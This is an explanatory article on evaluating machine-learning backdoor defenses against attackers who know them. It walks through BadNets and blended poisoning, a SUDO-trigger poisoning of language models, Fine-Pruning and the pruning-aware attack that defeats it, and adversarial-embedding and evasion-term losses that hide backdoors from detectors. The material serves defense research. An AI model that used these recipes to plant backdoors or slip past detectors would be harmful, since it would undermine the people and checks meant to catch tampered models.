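# Testing backdoor defenses against attackers who know them

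## Backdoors, defenses and what an attacker may know

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger (a small pattern in an image, a phrase in a text, or some other feature the attacker chose), the model does what the attacker wants. For example, a face-recognition system might let a stranger into a building, or a language model might start printing nonsense. A backdoor defense is any method for finding, removing or preventing such behavior.

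Researchers have published backdoor defenses since 2018, and most appear effective in the papers that introduce them. It is harder to test whether a defense would still work against an attacker who has read the paper. The answer depends on what the attacker can tamper with and what they know, so a tester has to specify both first.

### Planting a backdoor with bad data

A classifier picks up whatever regularities predict the labels in its training data, including regularities that somebody put there on purpose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used this to plant a patch trigger in a network that reads MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits:

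1. Pick a trigger. Theirs was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is always dark in the genuine images.
2. Copy a random share of the training images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Label the copies with the digit the attacker wants, whatever digit they actually show.
4. Put the copies into the training set and train the network.

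The network then reads digits correctly unless the corner is lit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tests the model on clean images will find nothing wrong. In some runs they also had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who can only tamper with data could not do. They repeated the attack on a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the detector classified over 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it on it, with 95% confidence.

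The other standard attack spreads the trigger thinly over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed each image *x* with a key pattern *k*, such as a picture of Hello Kitty:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120, a change that is easy to overlook. The attacker can use a small α in the poisoned training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and a larger α later to trigger the backdoor, because the attack succeeds more often as α rises. Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model this way without using knowledge of its architecture or training images. Adding 115 blended images to a training set of around 600,000 gave a success rate above 80%.

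### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Suppose a sign classifier has ten classes and the tester has 1,000 clean images, 100 per class. The model gets 950 right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The attacker's target class is "yield". The tester stamps the trigger on the 900 images that show something else, and 882 of them come out as "yield", so the ASR is 98%. (The 100 real yield signs stay out of the count. An honest model would label them "yield" anyway and would collect an ASR of about 10% for doing its job.)

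If a defense then reduces the ASR to 3% and clean accuracy to 94%, it has worked, at least against this attack. A defense can also reduce the ASR to 0% by breaking the model so badly that it answers "stop" to everything, but clean accuracy then falls to 10%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 183 defense papers, also reports experiments in which several defenses did similar damage, leaving models with almost no clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a large image benchmark.

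A defense that detects backdoored models without repairing them needs a different metric. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

### Where defenses look

A convenient way to sort defenses is by what they inspect.

- **Training data.** The defender looks for examples that sit apart from the rest of their class, often in the latent representation (the activations of a hidden layer).
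- **The trained model.** The defender looks for traces in its weights or behavior, for instance a small pattern that pushes every input into one class. Searching for such a pattern is called trigger inversion.
- **Incoming inputs.** The defender looks, while the model is in use, for an input whose predicted label stays the same even when most of the input changes.

Not every defender can use every kind of defense. For example, a company that downloads a finished model usually has no training set to filter. The methods all measure a *symptom*, some quantity that known backdoors happen to shift. Clean data can produce the same symptom, and an attacker may find a way to plant a backdoor without it.

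### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against another kind of attack, calls the threat model an integral part of the defense, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Backdoor attackers usually want a high ASR and clean accuracy close to that of an honest model. Threat models for backdoors differ mostly in what the attacker controls and knows.

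An attacker may have roughly three levels of control: poisoning part of the data, running the training procedure, or modifying a finished model directly. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also distinguishes these levels.

An attacker who can only poison training data is most plausible when that data is scraped from the web. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the images later. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's images. The buyer could replace those images but could not change the captions or control how anyone trains.

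A share this small may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In an example that Anthropic published from this work, the poisoned document starts with a normal sentence about plant cells, followed by the trigger phrase (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then gibberish.

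Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a dataset and a network architecture to a contractor and accepts the trained model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the contractor has never seen. The contractor can add data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand.

An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public repository without ever having contact with the people who download it. Retraining the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, but accuracy still fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on triggered ones. The concern now extends to language models, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for models whose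 weights anyone can download.

The useful distinction for testing is between the *poison-only attacker*, who alters part of the data but does not control training, and the *training-control attacker*, who trains the model or sets its loss or weights, and can inspect the result before handing it over. Recent defenses address both types. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who supplies a dataset and has no access to the architecture or the loss function. *ArcGen* (2025), a detector for finished models, assumes an attacker with full control over training.

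Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argue in *Fine-Pruning* that researchers should assume a weak attacker when presenting an attack, because the result is more alarming if even a weak attacker succeeds, and a strong one when presenting a defense. That seems right, though the choice should also depend on what the defender can control. A filter for training data cannot stop someone who delivers finished weights, and it would be odd to mark it down for that.

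### What the attacker knows

What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker controls. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses three levels of knowledge for attackers who face a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Slightly different levels are more useful for backdoor defenses, because many of them depend on random choices and a private set of clean images. The following grid combines these adjusted levels with what the attacker controls.

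| Attacker controls | Knows nothing of the defense | Knows the kind of defense | Knows its code and settings | Also knows its random seed and private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the data** (scraped images) | Buys an expired domain and puts a standard patch on the images | Chooses a fainter trigger, expecting a filter for outliers | Tries the poison on a surrogate model (a stand-in for the victim's) behind a copy of the filter | Tries it against the defender's own clean images too |
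| **The training process** (outsourced training) | Trains on poisoned data and returns the model | Trains the model to look ordinary inside | Adds the detector's score to the training loss | Trains against the exact images and random draws of the client's check |
| **The weights** (a downloaded model) | Edits a public model and uploads it again | Spreads the edit over many weights | Runs the scanner at home and re-edits until the model passes | Knows which random probes the scan will use |

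The phrase "white-box attacker" blurs the two axes. In NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it means an attacker with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, a definition broad enough to include attackers who know the mitigations. In backdoor papers it often means only that the attacker knows the *model*, which adds little if the attacker built it. *ArcGen* assumes its adversaries have "complete knowledge of the models". An attacker could have that knowledge without knowing that *ArcGen* exists. The decoy-shortcut defense assumes an attacker with less control, but its adaptive scenario does address the other axis, because the attacker is aware that the defense exists. That attacker could belong in either the second or the third column of the grid, which describe quite different opponents.

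### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive, or defense-aware, attack comes afterwards: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as one that the attacker constructs once the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense, with the threat model as the only restriction. (They were writing about adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. That field's formal rules for such tests come later.)

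By this definition, BadNets and the blended attack are about as static as an attack can be, because both date from 2017 and the first defenses aimed at them appeared in 2018. Abad and colleagues nevertheless found that defense papers still use these two attacks more than any others.

The case for assuming that an attacker knows the system is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Only the key has to stay secret. The reason is mostly practical. Many people handle a method, so it leaks, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key takes a minute.

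Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, so the tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. For example, the defender may keep secret the random values that the defense draws afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

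This puts the default attacker in the third column of the grid. A seed that the defender draws anew for each scan is a reasonable key, but it may add little protection, because an attacker who knows how the defender draws seeds can prepare for many of them at once. Private clean images are probably a worse key, because they are inconvenient to replace and an attacker can often collect similar ones.

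Real attackers often do not know what defenses they face. Someone who poisons a web page does not know which companies will scrape it or what filters they run, and a static test gives some evidence of how a defense performs against such attackers. But a defender cannot check that an attacker is ignorant, and anyone can look up a published defense.

### A detector that gets full marks

An invented example shows how much it can matter what an attacker knows. A defender working with ten-class image classifiers notices that backdoored models lean toward the target class when the input is meaningless. So the detector feeds a model 1,000 images of random noise, averages the probability the model gives to each class, and takes the highest average as its score *s*. A model that favored no class would score 0.10. Suppose 50 clean models score between 0.15 and 0.25, and 50 models with BadNets backdoors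 score between 0.40 and 0.60. With the alarm set at 0.30, the detector catches all 50 backdoored models and raises no false alarms. Its AUROC is 100%.

Now let a training-control attacker read the paper. The attacker adds noise images to the training batches and minimizes

L = L_clean + L_trigger + λ·max(0, s − 0.20)

The L_clean term rewards correct answers on clean images and L_trigger rewards the target label on triggered ones. The last part is an *evasion term*, a penalty on whatever the defense measures, and λ sets its weight. Random noise hardly ever contains the trigger, so the penalty and the backdoor barely compete. The new models score around 0.20, in among the clean ones. The AUROC drops to about 50%, and the ASR is still 98%. (An overeager attacker who pushed *s* all the way down to 0.10 would make the models stand out on the other side, and an alert defender could flip the test.)

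The original result was accurate, but the detector measured a property typical of BadNets models, which the attacker could remove while giving up almost nothing. A detector that measured something every backdoor needs would also have caught 50 out of 50 in the static test, so the test does not distinguish the good detector from the useless one. It can only rule out detectors that fail even against an attacker who isn't trying to evade them.

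The same knowledge is harder to use for the poison-only attacker, who can't edit the loss. The best option might be to add noise images to the dataset, with labels spread evenly over the ten classes. This is cruder than editing the loss, and someone looking through the data could well notice the images. The detector might keep some of its value against this attacker, and the only way to find out how much is to run the attack.

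## Fine-pruning (2018): an early defense that attacked itself

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu and colleagues proposed a way to remove backdoors, designed and ran an attack to get around it, and then added a second stage to counter that attack.

Fine-Pruning argues that a defense should face a strong attacker, so it assumes the outsourced-training attacker from BadNets, who controls the data, the training and even individual weights. This attacker cannot change the architecture or access the user's validation set, a held-back set of clean examples.

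Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors from earlier papers. In a face-recognition network trained on 1,283 people, a particular pair of sunglasses makes the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In a network that recognizes spoken digits, a noise pattern raises the predicted digit by one, so a spoken 3 is classified as 4. In a traffic-sign detector, a Post-it note on a sign makes the network mislabel it, and any wrong label counts as a success. For this untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues define ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs).

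### Deleting the neurons that clean inputs don't use

A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds a bias *b*, and outputs

a = max(0, w·x + b)

If the sum is zero or negative, the neuron outputs zero and is called dormant. Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activate neurons that clean images leave dormant, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in the face and speech networks. If a backdoor lives in spare neurons, a defender can delete them without knowing the trigger:

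1. Run the clean validation set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the validation set again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Deleting the first neurons changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use them. The defender next deletes the neurons that only the trigger uses, and the ASR collapses while clean accuracy holds. After that, the defender starts deleting neurons that clean inputs need. Because the defender can't see the ASR, a drop in clean accuracy is the only signal to stop.

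In the experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Pruning limited to a 4% loss of clean accuracy cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### Decoy neurons

All of this depends on the backdoor and the normal task using different neurons. An attacker who knows that can force them to share, and the *pruning-aware attack* does so in four steps:

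1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete the dormant neurons, just as the defender would.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the task and the backdoor, put a neuron back and try again.
4. Restore the deleted neurons, because the user expects the full architecture, but lower their biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

The defender now begins by deleting the restored neurons, which are decoys. The backdoor is in neurons that clean inputs also activate. The same neuron can respond to both clean inputs and the trigger because its output can vary in size. It might output 1 for an ordinary face and 5 for a face with the sunglasses, and the next layer can respond to the difference.

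Against this attack pruning was close to useless. By the time the ASR fell in the face network, clean accuracy was already below 23%. In the speech network, getting the ASR down to 13% cost 55% of clean accuracy, where it had cost 4% before. The traffic-sign backdoor also survived. The attacker paid very little for this, mainly a drop in the undefended traffic-sign ASR from 99% to 90%. (An evasion term in the training loss can also get a backdoor past pruning, as *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) demonstrated a year later.)

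### Retraining what is left

The second stage is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone has a blind spot, which follows from the formula for the neuron. Training changes a weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss *L*:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a)·x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

For example, a backdoor neuron with b = −0.5 might have a weighted sum w·x that never exceeds 0.3 on clean inputs but reaches 2.0 when the trigger is present. It would output 1.5 on triggered inputs and zero on every clean one, so its gradient on clean data would be zero and fine-tuning on that data would not change its weights.

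Pruning removes these neurons. An attacker can escape pruning by moving the backdoor into active neurons, but fine-tuning does update those. *Fine-pruning* therefore prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy and then ASR, as reported by Liu and colleagues.

| Backdoor | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
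| Faces | Baseline | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech | Baseline | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

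Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the two targeted backdoors and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It was less effective against the untargeted traffic-sign backdoor, where the ASR fell from 99% to 29% for the baseline attack and from 90% to 37% for the pruning-aware one. At an ASR of 37%, the network classifies about 55% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are easier because any mistake counts as a success.

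The gradient argument doesn't explain every result in the table. Fine-tuning alone cut the baseline face backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, which shouldn't happen if the neurons behind it were dormant on clean inputs. Perhaps some of the backdoor was in active neurons or in other layers.

### The attacker adapted to half the defense

The pruning-aware attack is adaptive in the strict sense, but only against pruning. Fine-pruning came later, in response to this attack, so the attack was not designed to defeat it. By Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's definition, both attacks in the table are therefore static attacks on fine-pruning.

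Liu and colleagues treat the choice of defense as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success rate (ASR). For speech, the payoff for fine-tuning is 0.555 against the baseline attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, while the payoff for fine-pruning is 0.968 and 0.986. They conclude that the defender should always choose fine-pruning. That's right for this game, but the attacker in it has only two options, both devised before fine-pruning. An adaptive test must also include an attack built against fine-pruning, which the attacker would choose.

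Liu and colleagues did see how such an attack might work. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker picks, so the attacker needs weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss (a point where small changes no longer reduce it) that still contains the backdoor. They could not rule out that such weights exist. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise amounts to training from scratch, but did not determine how much noise would be needed.

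### Getting a backdoor through both stages

The 2018 defense prunes only one of a network's many layers. Within that layer, the attacker seems to face a dilemma, because pruning removes dormant neurons and fine-tuning changes active ones.

The 2018 threat model lets the attacker set weights by hand, but the pruning-aware attack uses this ability only to lower some biases. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes an attacker who uses it more fully. In the convolutional layers, the attacker plants filters that respond to the trigger, checks whether pruning removes them, and picks other filters if it does. In the later, fully connected layers, the attacker sets biases so that the backdoor neurons output roughly zero on clean inputs. Those neurons then receive no gradient from fine-tuning, and the defender doesn't prune those layers.

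Hong and colleagues' backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 81% in the fine-pruning test, which allowed a 5% loss of clean accuracy. They describe pruning but no retraining after it, so the test may cover only the first stage of fine-pruning. In a separate test, five epochs of fine-tuning left the ASR at 88% or higher.

A cruder attack exploits the same weakness. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) considers an attacker who knows that the defender will prune the last convolutional layer. The attacker freezes that layer while training on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to form elsewhere. On one dataset the ASR was 100% before and after fine-pruning, and on another it rose from 79% to 89%. The tests used spiking networks, which process sequences of pulses, so the result may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers. The paper also reverses the pruning rule at one point, describing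 it as deleting the *most* active neurons instead of the least active.

The nearby minimum seems to exist as well. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, have the attacker rehearse the defense. The attacker first trains on poisoned data with an optimizer that prefers flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. This gives weights θ₀. Training then continues on clean data D at a low learning rate, minimizing

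L(D; θ) + R(θ₀, θ)

where *R* is a penalty for moving away from θ₀. The resulting model already fits clean data and still has its backdoor, so a defender's fine-tuning produces only small gradients and doesn't move it far. On two standard image datasets the ASR stayed near 100% through several kinds of fine-tuning, most of which cut ordinary backdoors to a few percent. Pham and colleagues did not prune before fine-tuning, so this isn't quite the missing column either. It does undercut the reason for expecting the second stage to catch whatever the first one misses.

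### Failures without a clever attacker

An attacker may not need to adapt this much. Siddharth Garg, one of the inventors of fine-pruning, tested it again in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020). The paper trained the sunglasses backdoor again with different hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and batch size), and fine-pruning reduced its ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons in the new network, so ordinary training had produced the overlap that the pruning-aware attack was built to create. In 2018, fine-tuning had completely removed a backdoor with this kind of overlap.

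Veldanda and Garg tried nine backdoored models in all and counted a defense as successful if it brought the ASR below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded on one of them. The models aren't a random sample, because Veldanda and Garg searched for effective attack settings, but any attacker who controls training can also search over learning rates.

Fine-pruning did slightly better in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025), which tested it against twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Five attacks fell below 20% ASR, but BadNets kept 72% and the other six kept more than 90%, including the blended attack of 2017 at 99.99%. Fine-pruning was the weakest of the four pruning defenses tested, even though it had more clean data than the other three. Since it failed here against BadNets and the blended attack, the two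 oldest static attacks in the field, the striking 2018 results probably depended a good deal on the particular networks and training settings. Xu and colleagues also built an attack in which the attacker finds the most suspicious neurons after every training epoch and resets them to the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor across the network. Its ASR was still 91% or more after fine-pruning.

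Results outside image recognition are mixed. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that fine-pruning removed most backdoors from language models that complete code, though one partly survived, and calls it a viable defense. But it took 3 GB of clean training data, and a user who has that much may not need to trust somebody else's model. On transformers for tabular data, *CatBack* (2025) found that pruning up to 90% of the neurons and then fine-tuning mostly failed, though it sometimes worked on small two-class datasets. In these tests, neither paper used an attack adapted to the defense.

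### Attack papers that test only the pruning

Some papers that report beating fine-pruning never ran its second stage, fine-tuning. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes fine-pruning as the progressive removal of dormant neurons and reports that the ASR stays near 100% until almost all 512 filters are gone. This shows that pruning alone fails, but Liu and colleagues had already shown that in 2018 and added fine-tuning for that reason.

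*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) also stops after pruning but says so, and argues that fine-tuning would be expected to restore clean accuracy rather than remove the backdoor. Results from *Sneaky Spikes*, which also uses spiking networks, give reason to doubt that. There, pruning alone failed, and fine-tuning alone could reduce the ASR about as much as the two together.

Leaving out retraining can reverse a test's result. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and reported that no existing defense could detect or mitigate it. Its fine-pruning test pruned the network gradually but never retrained it. When Xu and colleagues ran both pruning and retraining against the same attack, its ASR fell from 99.4% to 4.6%.

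## Adversarial embedding (2019): training the model to look clean inside

Fine-pruning repairs a finished model. Two other defenses from 2018 try to remove the poisoned examples from the training data so the defender can retrain on the rest. Both rely on poisoned and clean examples usually being far apart in the model's latent representation. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Te Juin Lester Tan and Reza Shokri trained backdoored models whose latent representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap.

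### Two filters for training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the first filter:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the latent representation R(x) of every example with that label, and subtract their average R̄.
3. Find the direction *v* (a vector of length 1) in which these centered representations vary most.
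4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most a share ε of the class is poison, remove 1.5ε.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The direction *v* tends to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Suppose neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and their averages are a distance Δ apart. Mixing the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between the averages. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 8σ, that is 0.09 × 64σ² ≈ 5.8σ², much more than the variance within either group. So *v* lies close to that line, and the poisoned examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, a condition that requires a larger gap when there is less poison.

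In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 gave an ASR of 89.8%. The filter missed only 7 of them, and the retrained network had an ASR of 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The same method failed when applied to the raw pixels.

The other filter is activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It also starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender takes the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers per example, and splits the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

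K-means always returns two clusters, even when the data is clean, so the defender has to check whether one of them is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. The new network mostly classifies genuine sevens as sevens, but it classifies sixes that were given a trigger and mislabeled as sevens as sixes. On MNIST with 10% poison, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

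Chen, Carvalho and colleagues attribute the separation to the network using different features to reach the same label. A stop sign with a sticker still activates stop-sign features, plus whatever responds to the sticker. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest two more possible explanations. The network may learn an unusually strong response to the trigger because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task. These are reasons to expect separation from ordinary training, but they don't show that a backdoor needs it.

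### Adding an evasion term

Ordinary training on poisoned data minimizes a classification loss L(f(x), y), where *y* is the true label for a clean image and the attacker's target for a triggered one. This loss depends only on the model's output, so it doesn't matter where the hidden layers put the two kinds of image. Tan and Shokri add an evasion term that depends on the latent representation z(x):

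L(f(x), y) + λ·L_rep(z(x))

The first version of the attack targets only the pruning step of Neural Cleanse. The defender recovers the trigger by trigger inversion, then compares each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered images and deletes the neurons with the largest differences.

The attacker runs this pruning on an ordinary backdoored model to find which neurons it would delete. The evasion term then trains those neurons to output only *k* times their old values, where *k* is at most 0.00001, while the other neurons keep theirs. If a neuron averaged 0.2 on clean images and 3.2 on triggered ones, a *k* of 0.00001 shrinks the difference from 3.0 to 0.00003. The later layers learn to respond to the weaker signal, and the defender deletes healthy neurons first.

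A defender could undo this trick by dividing each difference by the neuron's normal range, because both have shrunk by the same factor.

The general version, which Tan and Shokri call adversarial embedding, does not depend on a particular statistic. It splits the model into the layers *H* that produce the latent representation and the layers *C* that turn it into a label, so f(x) = C(H(x)). A second network, the discriminator *D*, receives H(x) and estimates the probability that *x* contains the trigger. With B = 1 for triggered images and B = 0 for clean ones, its loss is the usual cross-entropy:

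L_D = −[B·log D(H(x)) + (1 − B)·log(1 − D(H(x)))]

The discriminator minimizes L_D. Meanwhile the model minimizes

L(C(H(x)), y) − λ·L_D

The minus sign means that the model's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises. For example, if *D* gives a triggered image a probability of 0.95, *D*'s loss is only 0.05. If the model changes *H* so that *D* can do no better than 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69. The discriminator then trains on the new representations and may find another difference, which the model learns to remove. The classification loss keeps the backdoor working throughout.

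If no discriminator could separate backdoored inputs from clean ones using that layer's activations, a defender could not do so with any number computed from them, including the score along *v*, the cluster and the average activation. The general version may therefore also work against defenses that the loss does not include.

The match can't be perfect, though. If triggered images had exactly the same distribution as clean images of all classes, *C* would assign them to the target class no more often than it does clean images, and the backdoor would be gone. But triggered images can overlap with clean images *of the target class*, which is enough to defeat these filters because they examine one label at a time.

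The discriminator is also only one way to measure the difference. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a 2021 attack by Doan and colleagues that instead uses a mathematical distance between the two distributions and trains the trigger itself to reduce that distance.

### The results

Tan and Shokri trained two types of image classifier, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. Ordinary training on this data produced the static attack. For the adaptive attack, they trained the same models further with the discriminator, for 1,000 epochs for VGG on CIFAR-10 and 30 epochs for each of the other three models.

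They then ran each filter on the attacker's model and trained a new network on the remaining data. For activation clustering, they assumed the defender would always discard the cluster with the higher share of poison. The table gives the ASR of the new networks.

| Model and data | Spectral signatures, static attack | Spectral signatures, adaptive attack | Activation clustering, static attack | Activation clustering, adaptive attack |
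|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

Spectral signatures did about as well as random removal, or worse. On CIFAR-10, the 2,241 poisoned images made up 31% of the target class, and the filter removed 1.5 times that share, or about 47% of the class. Random removal would have left about 53% of the poisoned images; the filter left 47% with VGG and 63% with DenseNet. On GTSRB, random removal would have left 31%, but the filter left 54% and 69%, respectively, so most of the images it removed were clean. The best result, VGG on CIFAR-10, still left 1,050 poisoned images, and Tran and colleagues had often needed only 250 to plant a backdoor in the same dataset.

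For VGG, the general attack hid the poison better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true split between clean and poisoned images, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The attack lowered the index from 0.998 to 0.0006 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.997 to 0.642 on GTSRB.

There is less evidence on pruning, because Tan and Shokri left out the two of four combinations in which pruning failed even against the static attack. With DenseNet on GTSRB, pruning removed the static backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. Against the version of the attack aimed at pruning, accuracy collapsed and the ASR rose. With VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning could still remove the backdoor after general adversarial embedding, but only once accuracy had fallen to about 20%, where random guessing gives 10%. These tests gave the defender the exact trigger, which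 a real defender would have to reconstruct.

### The attacker did the defender's job

The results for the two filters have a serious problem. Both filters begin with the defender training a network, but in these experiments the attacker trained it.

The original filter papers exclude attackers who control training. Tran and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm, but the user trains the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot manipulate the training process or the final model. Qi and colleagues object that Tan and Shokri's attack and several later ones aren't data-poisoning attacks, because the attacker controls training. Xu and colleagues class such attacks as supply-chain attacks, because the attacker delivers a finished model. Tan and Shokri's attack falls outside the filters' threat model, so by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's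 definition it was not a valid adaptive test of either filter as published.

Both attacks use the same poisoned images and differ only in the attacker's weights. These filters were meant for a defender who trains a network on the data in the ordinary way. The table suggests that such a defender, ignoring the attacker's weights, would get the static results, an ASR of 1.5% or 1.9% for VGG on CIFAR-10. The evasion term is part of the attacker's loss, so it isn't passed on with the data. *Pick your Poison* (2023) makes the general point that a data-poisoning attacker can control what a model learns but not how the model encodes it.

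It is hard to think of a defender whom the experiment fits. They would have to receive both a model and its training data, and use the model to check the data. But both filters require the ability to train a network, so this defender could train one at the start. An attacker who supplies both the model and the data could also leave the poisoned images out of the dataset, so neither filter would have anything to find.

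The setting the filters were designed for is still common. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, again after training on the suspect data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* assumes the defender has full control over training.

Tan and Shokri also criticize earlier defenses for implicitly assuming that the attacker doesn't know about them. This is only partly fair to activation clustering. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did discuss an attacker who tries to evade it. They said this attacker would need poisoned examples that resemble the target class inside the network, whatever architecture and settings the defender chooses. They saw no obvious way to make such examples and called for further work, but they didn't try to make any.

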